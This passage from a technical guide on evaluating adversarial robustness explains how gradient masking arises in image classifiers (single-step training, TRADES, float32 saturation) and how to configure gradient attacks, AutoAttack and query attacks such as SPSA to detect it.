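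Other measurements helped rule out a simple flattening of the loss. The average gradient of the adversarially trained Inception v3 was larger than that of the ordinary model, 0.17 compared with 0.10. But its single-step and multi-step attacks moved in less similar directions, with an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.02 instead of 0.13. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the original image. Examples built on the adversarially trained model were also weaker against other networks, so training had weakened the attack itself, not just taught the model to resist it.

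This kind of masking mainly works against weak gradient attacks. The model remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and starting from a random point helps because it moves the attack out of the curved region. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker who can read the model's confidences could run the random-step attack through queries, using finite differences to estimate the gradient at the shifted point. Very small finite differences centred on the original image would only reproduce the misleading gradient.

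Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST model trained this way had over 90% accuracy against the random-step attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. Ensemble adversarial training takes some of the training examples from other, fixed models, whose gradients the trained model cannot influence. On Inception v3, it reduced the error rate under the strongest transferred attack from 40.8% to about 34%. It also made a two-step attack stronger than the random-step attack again, but the model was still not robust to white-box multi-step attacks.

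Researchers later looked for ways to keep using single-step training, which takes little compute. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) attributes the masking to overfitting on single-step examples and counters it by varying the rate at which training randomly switches off parts of the network. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) adds penalty terms to the training loss. Both papers report models that are robust to single-step and multi-step attacks.

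### Training against one norm and testing against another

Training with multi-step PGD can also produce masking. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an MNIST model against PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Under that norm there was no sign of masking, since PGD lowered accuracy to 91.1% and a decision-based attack lowered it only to 98.5%. Under the $\ell_2$ norm with a budget of 2, PGD lowered accuracy to 78.1%, but the Boundary Attack, which is also decision-based, lowered it to 14.0%. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the best gradient attack lowered accuracy to 66.9% and a decision-based attack lowered it to 15.0%.

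The cause was a few filters in the network's first layer that had learned to act as thresholds. Each outputs zero until a pixel exceeds 0.3, after which its output rises. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can raise them only to 0.3, so the filters never switch on and the remaining loss is smooth. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 2 can switch the filters on by raising 16 pixels from 0 to 0.5. But each filter's derivative is zero until the pixel passes the threshold, so PGD can't use the gradient to choose which 16 pixels to raise.

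Here too, a query attack has to try changes large enough to cross the threshold. The Boundary Attack does this because it starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original. In the cases Tramèr and Boneh plotted, the decision-based attacks succeeded in directions perpendicular to the one PGD had explored.

A model trained directly against $\ell_2$ attacks showed no sign of masking, with 74.7% accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD and 81.7% under the Boundary Attack. The masked model had a higher PGD accuracy of 78.1%, so masking would have been the better solution as measured by the training attack. Masking did appear in models trained against all three norms at once. One had 75.7% accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack, and 52.4% when the attacker could choose the best attack from all three norms for each image. *Adversarial Robustness Against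 the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found masked gradients in MNIST models trained in these ways.

The threshold trick depends on MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels. On CIFAR-10, the model that Tramèr and Boneh trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 17.6% accuracy under the best $\ell_1$ gradient attack and 52.7% under the decision-based one, so the gradient attack was stronger, as is usual. Because of the MNIST result, an evaluator still has to compare gradient and query attacks separately for every norm in which a defence claims robustness.

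### Masking in TRADES training

TRADES, introduced in 2019, is a widely used form of adversarial training. It minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the original input. The second penalises the largest change in the model's output that an attack can cause, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. During training, a 10-step version of PGD searches for this largest change.

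Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that this procedure masks gradients in some training runs and not in others, even when only the random seed differs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a budget of 8/255. Two runs with identical settings gave these accuracies:

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
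|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Strongest white-box attack in AutoAttack | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| Square Attack (score-based) | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack (all four attacks) | 20.3% | 10.4% |

In the regular run, Square Attack is weaker than the best white-box attack, as expected. In the unstable run, accuracy is 16.6 points lower under Square Attack than under PGD. Part of that gap arises because PGD with 10 steps is a weak attack, but Square Attack also beats AutoAttack's best gradient attack by 6.7 points. The unstable model looks better than the regular one under PGD, although it is much less robust. Researchers often save the version of a model with the highest PGD accuracy during training, which favours versions with masked gradients.

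Li and colleagues classed a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. Small values of $\beta$, small batches and high learning rates made this more likely. With a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100:

| $\beta$ | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
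| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 128, reducing the learning rate to 0.01 eliminated the unstable runs. The number of classes also seemed to matter, since only one of six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable with $\beta = 1$ and batches of 256. Lowering the learning rate during training did not help when $\beta$ was 1. All three runs were unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

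To follow the masking as it developed, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It estimates how much more loss an attack could gain by moving from its final point $x^k$ to the best point within the budget, if the gradient $g$ at $x^k$ were accurate everywhere. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget,

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ g \big\rangle = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \big\langle x^k - x,\ g\big\rangle .$$

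Suppose PGD can change a single pixel by up to 8 grey levels and has raised it by 8. If the slope is still +0.5 per level, FOSC is $4 - 4 = 0$, because the pixel has moved as far as it can in the right direction. If the slope is −0.5, FOSC is $4 + 4 = 8$, because following the gradient would now move the pixel all the way back. A high value means the attack has not converged, which is typical of a jagged loss.

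In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while PGD accuracy fluctuated only slightly. The signs of the gradients also began to differ between successive PGD steps. In some epochs, the model classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones. Li and colleagues infer that the model had overfitted to the training attack, which is designed to push the model's output away from its output on the clean image rather than away from the correct label. Training with ordinary PGD instead reduced the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy from 14.7 points to 4.2, about the same as in regular runs, but also lowered accuracy on clean images to 50.3%.

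FOSC can miss masked gradients because it is also zero when the gradient is zero. Li and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of little masking, but a loss that is completely flat, as on the steps of a staircase, gives the lowest possible value. *AUTO-ART* uses FOSC to screen models for masked gradients before running compute-intensive attacks. Any such screen also needs to check the size of the gradient.

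Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. In one, accuracy on the training images dipped at epoch 142 and FOSC fell almost to zero, apparently because a difficult batch had caused a large change in the weights. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold, and they never saved a version whose FOSC was too high. When they repeated the unstable runs with the same seeds and these changes, average accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0% under AutoAttack and fell from 27.6% to 24.5% under PGD. Adversarial weight perturbation, which smooths the loss by disturbing the weights during training, did not prevent instability in any of the 20 runs that used it. All these experiments used one architecture, so other networks may become unstable at different settings.

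### Saturated outputs in 32-bit arithmetic

An undefended model can also have useless gradients if it is extremely confident. Consider a classifier with two classes, and let $g$ now stand for the gap between its logits, the raw scores that it converts to probabilities. The probabilities are

$$p_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad p_{\text{other}} = \frac{e^{-g}}{1+e^{-g}},$$

and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the two logits is $(p_{\text{correct}} - 1,\ p_{\text{other}})$. In exact arithmetic, neither number is ever zero.

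Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which the next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$. Once the gap $g$ reaches $24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$, $e^{-g}$ is no more than $2^{-24}$, and the sum $1 + e^{-g}$ rounds to 1. The correct class then has a probability of exactly 1, and the first part of the gradient is zero.

The other probability is still $e^{-g}$, because the format can represent numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near 1. It has full precision down to $2^{-126}$, which corresponds to a gap of about 87.3. Smaller values are stored as less precise "subnormal" numbers, until the probability rounds to zero at a gap of about 104. Some systems replace subnormal numbers with zero to save time, and there the probability becomes zero at a gap of about 87.3.

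| Logit gap | Correct class | Other class | Cross-entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $(-4.5 \times 10^{-5},\ 4.5 \times 10^{-5})$ |
| 17 | 1 | $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $(0,\ 4.1 \times 10^{-8})$ |
| 36.6 | 1 | $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ | $(0,\ 1.3 \times 10^{-16})$ |
| 97.8 | 1 | $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$, or 0 | $(0,\ 3.4 \times 10^{-43})$, or $(0, 0)$ |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | $(0, 0)$ |

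When the logit gap is between 16.6 and 87.3, this loss still gives an attack a gradient to follow, but following it only raises the other class's logit and no longer lowers the correct one. PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget can still use such a tiny gradient, though further multiplications during backpropagation can reduce it to zero at a somewhat smaller gap. Once the gradients for both logits are zero, the gradient for every input value is exactly zero. With more than two classes, this happens only when the gradient for every wrong class's logit underflows, so it depends on the wrong class with the highest logit.

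The 36.6 and 97.8 in the table come from *Busting the Paper Ballot*, which calculated the last layer by hand for two similar images. The gradient was usable at a gap of 36.6 but zero at 97.8. Since $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$ is a subnormal number, the zero implies that something in the calculation discarded subnormals. The paper also attributes the problem partly to TensorFloat-32, a reduced format that PyTorch, which the study used, applies by default to convolutions on recent NVIDIA hardware. That format has fewer digits but the same range of exponents, so it can change the logits slightly but does not by itself change the gap at which underflow occurs. With 64-bit numbers, full precision would last until a gap of about 708.

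### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

*Busting the Paper Ballot* examined classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The images are 40 by 50 pixels and the task is easy. One training set contained 42,679 greyscale images of blank and filled bubbles. A larger set added 423,703 artificial marks designed to be hard to classify. The researchers trained six types of model on each set: a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 parameters, three convolutional networks, and two vision transformers with about 57 million parameters each. All the trained models except one SVM classified at least 99.9% of ordinary bubbles correctly.

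The researchers then ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles against three of the model types. For ResNet-20, a convolutional network trained on the smaller set, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. For SimpleCNN, a three-layer network, the same was true of all 500 filled bubbles but none of the blank ones. The average probability that SimpleCNN gave the wrong class on the blank bubbles was about $10^{-21}$, which is well above the point of underflow. The SVM had no zero gradients.

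A stronger test used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with budgets of up to 255/255. At that budget the attacker may replace the image with any other, so accuracy should be 0%. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD left these accuracies:

| Model | Trained on plain bubbles | Trained with artificial marks |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 45.3% |
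| ResNet-20 | 100% | 64.4% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0% | 0% |
| Twins (transformer) | 0% | 0% |

SimpleCNN's 50% accuracy matches the share of test images that were filled bubbles. With a loss based on the logits, the same attack reduced every model's accuracy to 0%. The error also occurred at a realistic budget of 4/255, where the ResNet-20 trained with artificial marks had 16.8% accuracy under the cross-entropy loss and 0% under the logit loss. The ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles had 100% accuracy under both losses at 4/255 and 8/255, so zero gradients did not change the measured result at those budgets.

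The study concentrated on white-box attacks, but rounding would cause the same difficulty for query attacks that use the model's probabilities. Suppose a score-based attack reduces the gap between a model's logits from 110 to 105. The probabilities remain exactly 1 and 0, so they do not reflect the progress. If the attack received the logits instead, it could measure the change. A decision-based attack does not use the probabilities, so their rounding does not affect it.

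## Setting up the gradient attack so that the comparison is fair

If a query attack beats a badly run gradient attack, the result is no evidence about the model, because better settings may put the gradient attack back in front. Croce and Hein published enough results to see how often this happens. They ran Square Attack, a score-based query attack, on 31 CIFAR-10 models with $\ell_\infty$ budgets, along with two versions of the same gradient attack. The first version used the cross-entropy loss and lost to Square Attack on 7 of the 31 models. The second used a different loss, called DLR, and aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. It beat Square Attack on 6 of those 7. These are the accuracies left on four of the seven models and on one ordinary adversarially trained model:

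| Defence | Gradient attack, cross-entropy | Gradient attack, targeted DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the softmax loss (2020) | 89.5% | 0% | 35.8% |
| Control of level sets (2019) | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (2019) | 69.6% | 29.7% | 66.8% |
| k-WTA (2020) | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| Adversarial training with PGD (2018) | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% |

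On the first model, a query attack outperformed the gradient attack with cross-entropy loss by 54 points, although a gradient attack with a different loss could break the model completely. Only k-WTA, whose gradients are deliberately useless, still lost more accuracy to the query attack than to the gradient attack.

### Giving both attacks the same problem

Both attacks must search for the same errors in the same system. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to attack the full defence, so the attacked function should include every step applied to an input before the final decision, such as resizing, noise removal or a detector that rejects suspicious images. If one of these steps has no useful derivative, the evaluator can approximate its gradient but should still run the step itself.

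Both attacks must also have the same budget, measured on the same pixel scale. Many networks rescale pixel values before the first layer, so it is easy to give the attacks different budgets by mistake if one works before the rescaling and the other after it. Suppose the rescaling divides pixel values by 0.25. A budget of 0.031 applied after that division permits a change of only about 2 grey levels in the original image, instead of about 8. A budget of 0.031 is also slightly smaller than 8/255. It equals 7.9 grey levels, so the largest change it permits is 7 levels if the evaluator stores the results as 8-bit images.

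Both attacks should start from the same test images, normally those the model classifies correctly. The same code should then check, for each attack's outputs, that the change is within the budget, the pixel values are valid and the full defence makes an error. If the defence can reject an input, the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether a rejection counts as an error.

### Choosing the loss

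In the formulas below, $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ is its probability and $y$ is the correct class. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Cross-entropy fails when a model's probabilities saturate, as they did in the ballot classifiers. Croce and Hein showed this on the level-set model in the table by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which does not change any predicted label. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the same attack much stronger.

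Cross-entropy can also lead an attack to the wrong place when its gradients are perfectly accurate. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate this with a classifier that has two inputs and three classes:

$$z_0 = 0.2x_0 + 0.8x_1,\qquad z_1 = 0.9x_0 + 0.4x_1,\qquad z_2 = 0.3x_0 + 0.9x_1.$$

Suppose the correct class is 0, the input is $(-0.5,\ 0.45)$ and each value can change by up to 0.1. The margin in the last column is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so it is positive only if the model misclassifies the input.

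| Point | $z_0$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: $(-0.5,\ 0.45)$ | 0.260 | −0.270 | 0.255 | 0.949 | −0.005 |
| Highest cross-entropy: $(-0.4,\ 0.35)$ | 0.200 | −0.220 | 0.195 | 0.975 | −0.005 |
| Highest margin: $(-0.4,\ 0.55)$ | 0.360 | −0.140 | 0.375 | 0.964 | 0.015 |

A perfect search for the highest cross-entropy ends at a point the model still classifies correctly, even though an adversarial example is available. The loss rose because class 1 gained probability, but class 1 was too far behind to become the model's prediction. Xia and colleagues found similar cases in an adversarially trained image classifier. Some failed attacks raised the loss as much as successful ones, but spread the model's confidence over several classes without making any wrong class dominant.

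The logit margin avoids both problems:

$$\mathrm{Margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

If an adversarial example exists, the highest possible margin is positive. The margin also does not pass through the probabilities, so it does not saturate with them. Its weakness is that it grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, and a defence with an extreme scale could in principle still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to remove this dependence:

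$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. If the correct class has a logit of 9 and the next two have 5 and 1, the loss is $-4/8 = -0.5$. Multiplying all the logits by 100, or adding 100 to each, does not change the loss. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model classifies the input correctly and becomes positive when the model misclassifies it. Across the models and versions of PGD that Croce and Hein compared, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

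DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on a two-class problem such as reading ballots. It also doesn't solve the problem of a model whose output jumps, as the k-WTA result shows. On randomised defences, it may produce errors by such a small margin that the defence's next random choice reverses them. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the correct class's probability after the first error. In Croce and Hein's tests, it left lower accuracy than DLR on all nine randomised models, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. It also worked better than DLR against the detection-based defence that Pintor and colleagues attacked.

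Since no loss is best everywhere, an evaluator should run cross-entropy and at least one logit-based loss, and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. On five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, Xia and colleagues found that going from cross-entropy alone to 22 losses, most of them aimed at a particular class, lowered accuracy under attack by 5 to 6 points. Some of that drop may come from making 22 times as many attempts. Their PGD also used a step size of $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so a pixel starting from its original value could change by the full $\epsilon$ only if its gradient never changed sign.

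### Step size, random starts and target classes

A step size that is too small leaves parts of the budget unexplored, and one that is too large makes the attack jump back and forth across good points. With a budget of 8 grey levels, a pixel that starts at one end of its range must move 16 levels to reach the other, so ten steps of one level are not enough.

Croce and Hein tested PGD with step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$. On average, $\epsilon/4$ with momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) worked best, but the best setting varied from model to model. On most models $2\epsilon$ was much worse than the smaller steps. Where it was best, they suspected that the defence had made the loss unsuitable for following gradients, and that PGD with such large steps was working as a partly informed random search. An evaluator who finds that $2\epsilon$ works best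 therefore has a hint of masking before running any query attack.

Several random starts protect against an unlucky starting point. If one start has a 20% chance of breaking an image, ten independent starts have an 89% chance. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 starting points worked well in earlier research.

Targeted runs add another kind of variety. An untargeted attack mostly lowers the score of the correct class, whereas a targeted attack raises the score of one chosen wrong class $t$. The targeted form of DLR is

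$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})} .$$

The denominator includes the fourth-highest logit so that the loss has a gradient even when the target is the third-ranked class. If the denominator were still $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$, the loss in that case would be exactly −1 everywhere nearby.

Croce and Hein compared an untargeted DLR attack with five random starts to a targeted DLR attack with nine runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted attack reduced accuracy more on 35 of the 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points, though part of the difference is due to its extra runs. On MNIST the untargeted attack was usually better. Square Attack, a query attack, beat both on eight of the nine MNIST models, by up to about 4 points, so a gradient attack can do worse than a query attack even when its loss and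 targets are chosen carefully.

The attack should check the model's label at every step and save the first point that causes an error. If it saves only the point with the highest loss, it can miss an error, because the model may classify that point correctly, as in the three-class example. The image the code returns after a failed attack also matters. Pintor and colleagues found that AutoAttack returned the original image in that case. This makes no difference to an attack on the model itself, but it distorts a transfer test, in which the evaluator wants to try the strongest altered image on another model.

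### Checking that the attack has converged

An attack has converged when more steps no longer make it stronger. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting its success rate against the number of steps and adding steps until the curve levels off. It is also useful to plot the loss for a single image, which should rise at most steps. If it often falls, a smaller step size may help.

The simplest way to test whether the attack runs for enough steps is to double the number. If 200 steps break more images than 100, 100 was too few, and the evaluator should try 400. Although 1,000 steps are usually enough for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues cite a case in which a million were needed.

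The loss curve can level off even when the attack has not found the worst inputs. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with a fixed step size levelled off after a few steps, and a better-tuned attack reached a higher loss. If a model's gradients are zero, the curve is flat from the start. The evaluator should repeat the doubling test with other step sizes and starting points, and check that the loss rose at all.

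### How Auto-PGD adapts its step size

Auto-PGD, or APGD, replaces the fixed step size with a rule that responds to the attack's progress. It is the gradient attack in the table at the start of this section. The user chooses only the loss and the number of steps $N$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each update first takes an ordinary PGD step of size $\eta$ and then mixes in the direction of the previous update:

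$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla L(x^k))\big),$$
$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big).$$

Here $z^{k+1}$ is an image, not a logit, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, APGD halves it if either of these conditions holds:

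- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. As the steps get smaller, the attack moves from a broad search to a local one. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and the gaps between checkpoints then shrink to 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and would end at one sixteenth of a grey level if APGD halved it at every checkpoint.

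This schedule depends on $N$, so a doubling test of APGD needs a new run with $2N$ steps. Continuing the old run would only add tiny steps at the end.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were models on which a step size of $2\epsilon$ worked best.

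### What AutoAttack combines

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps from one starting point.
- APGD with targeted DLR, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

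Using several attacks together protects against the failure of any one of them. Across the models Croce and Hein tested, APGD with cross-entropy fell as much as 89 points behind the best attack, Square Attack as much as 70 and FAB as much as 59. APGD with targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind. FAB found no errors on k-WTA. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein dropped FAB, used untargeted losses and averaged 20 gradients at each step.

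AutoAttack's combined accuracy is unsuitable for detecting masked gradients because it merges the gradient and query results. For the gradient result, the evaluator should count an image as broken if any of the three white-box attacks succeeds on it, and should run Square Attack separately on the same images. On k-WTA the combined accuracy was 18.5%, which does not show that the query attack caused most of the drop.

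### Differences between attack libraries

Attacks with the same name may differ greatly. APGD in the Python library Torchattacks uses 10 steps and cross-entropy by default, whereas AutoAttack uses 100 steps and two losses.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured such differences systematically. It tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six libraries and the inventors' own code, mostly with default settings. Each attack had up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The optimality score compares an attack with the best result any tested attack achieved on each image, over a range of perturbation budgets. A score of 100% means that the attack always found the smallest known change that causes an error.

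| Version of APGD | Images and norm | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors' code | CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 90.9% |
| ART | CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | about 26% |
| AdvLib | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 95.9% |
| Inventors' code | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 36.2% |
| AdvLib | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 97.0% |
| Inventors' code | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 39.1% |

On CIFAR-10, ART used five random starts by default and the attack's original code used one, so ART ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. Cinà and colleagues noted this difference in loss but did not isolate its effect.

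These gaps do not convert directly into points of robust accuracy, because the score covers many budgets and the limit on passes penalises restarts. An evaluator checking for masked gradients has no such limit, so five starts would normally be better than one. Still, the results show that a default setting can turn a strong attack into one of the worst in the benchmark without an error message.

Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors. Torchattacks' version of the DeepFool attack could fail while processing a batch of images, and an attack in the Foolbox library crashed during its projection step. Returning the last point is a fault that is harder to notice than a crash. Their benchmark avoided it by recording the best adversarial example that each attack encountered, whatever its code returned. No attack reached 100% optimality, which is another reason to combine several.

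### Conditions to meet before running a query attack

- The gradient attack runs through the full defence, with the budget, test images and success rule that the query attack will use.
- It includes cross-entropy and a logit-based loss, with both untargeted and targeted runs.
- The evaluator has tried several step sizes, or used APGD, with about 10 random starts.
- The code saves any adversarial example it encounters, and the evaluator has checked the library's default settings.
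- The loss rises during the attack, and doubling the number of steps breaks no more images.
- The same code breaks a similar model without the defence.
- The evaluator has saved the result for every image, not just the overall accuracy.

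## Choosing and running the query attack

A poorly chosen query attack can leave masked gradients undetected. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, tested four score-based attacks on an MNIST model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They measured the model's accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks, where PGD was known to fail because of masked gradients. Each query attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image.

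| Attack | Budget 2.0 | Budget 2.5 | Budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.0, SignHunter, Bandits and SimBA all did worse than a single run of PGD, so an evaluator who ran only these query attacks would have seen no sign of masking. SignHunter always changes every pixel by the same amount, which is 2/28, or about 0.07, for 784 pixels and a budget of 2.0. That is too little to switch on threshold filters like the ones Tramèr and Boneh found in such models.

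### SPSA step by step

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates the slope of the loss from random probes and then moves the image downhill. Uesato and colleagues used it to minimise the logit margin with its sign reversed, $J(x) = z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$, which is negative when the model makes an error. Starting from the current image $x_t$, each step works as follows:

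1. Draw $n$ random patterns $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Each pattern has one entry for every input value, and each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each pattern, query the model at $x_t + \delta v_i$ and $x_t - \delta v_i$, where $\delta$ is the probe size, and compute
$$g_i = \frac{J(x_t + \delta v_i) - J(x_t - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i .$$
3. Average the $n$ results and move against the average: $x' = x_t - \alpha \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
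4. Project $x'$ back into the perturbation budget to get $x_{t+1}$.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and $J$ rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second. Along the pattern (+1, +1), the slope is 4, so $g = (4, 4)$. Along (+1, −1), the slope is 2, so $g = (2, -2)$. The average is (3, 1), the true gradient. Each estimate alone is wrong because it mixes the effects of the two pixels. Averaging removes this error exactly here, but with random patterns on a real image the error shrinks only gradually.

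Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 patterns per step, a probe size of 0.01 and at most 100 steps. They started from a random point in the budget and used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each input value. They stopped once $J$ fell below −5, which meant the image was clearly misclassified. This often took fewer than ten steps, but a full 100-step run needs about 1.64 million queries for one image.

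The probe size determines which jumps in the loss the attack can detect. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a probe size of 0.01 moves each value by about 2.5 grey levels in each direction. If a defence rounds pixels more coarsely than that, the evaluator should also try larger probes. The probes may go outside the perturbation budget because they only measure the slope, but the image that the attack returns has to stay inside it.

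### How many probes a step needs

The number of probes needed for an accurate direction depends on the number of input values, $d$. Suppose the loss is linear near the image, with gradient $g$. Then each probe returns $g_i = (g \cdot v_i)\,v_i$. Its average over all possible patterns is exactly $g$, but its average squared length is $d\,\|g\|^2$, because it contains a large random component. Averaging $n$ independent probes keeps the mean and shrinks the random component:

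$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{n+d-1}{n}\,\|g\|^2 .$$

The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d-1}} .$$

| Probes per step | Queries per step | CIFAR-10 ($d$ = 3,072) | ImageNet ($d$ = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
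| 100,000 | 200,000 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

On a linear loss, the progress from a step of fixed Euclidean length is proportional to this cosine. With 100 probes on CIFAR-10, each step makes about 18% as much progress as a step along the true gradient. For an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient, progress depends on the share of correct signs. If all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, 100 probes give the correct sign for about 57% of entries on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for 8,192.

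Taking many steps can partly make up for noisy gradient estimates. If the gradient stays the same, 100 steps with 100 probes each average out the noise about as well as one step with 10,000 probes, whose estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the true gradient. On a real network, the gradient changes as the attack alters the image, so earlier probes become less relevant.

Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of small batches of probes on an undefended ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50 with 75% accuracy. They ran three score-based attacks for up to 300 steps on 100 images, with a budget of 2/255. One was ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which measures slopes one input value at a time. Another was NES (natural evolution strategies), which usually draws its random probes from a normal distribution. The second column below comes from the formula, and the others show the accuracy left:

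| Probes per step | Cosine on a linear loss | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.04 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 0.06 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 0.12 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0.23 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

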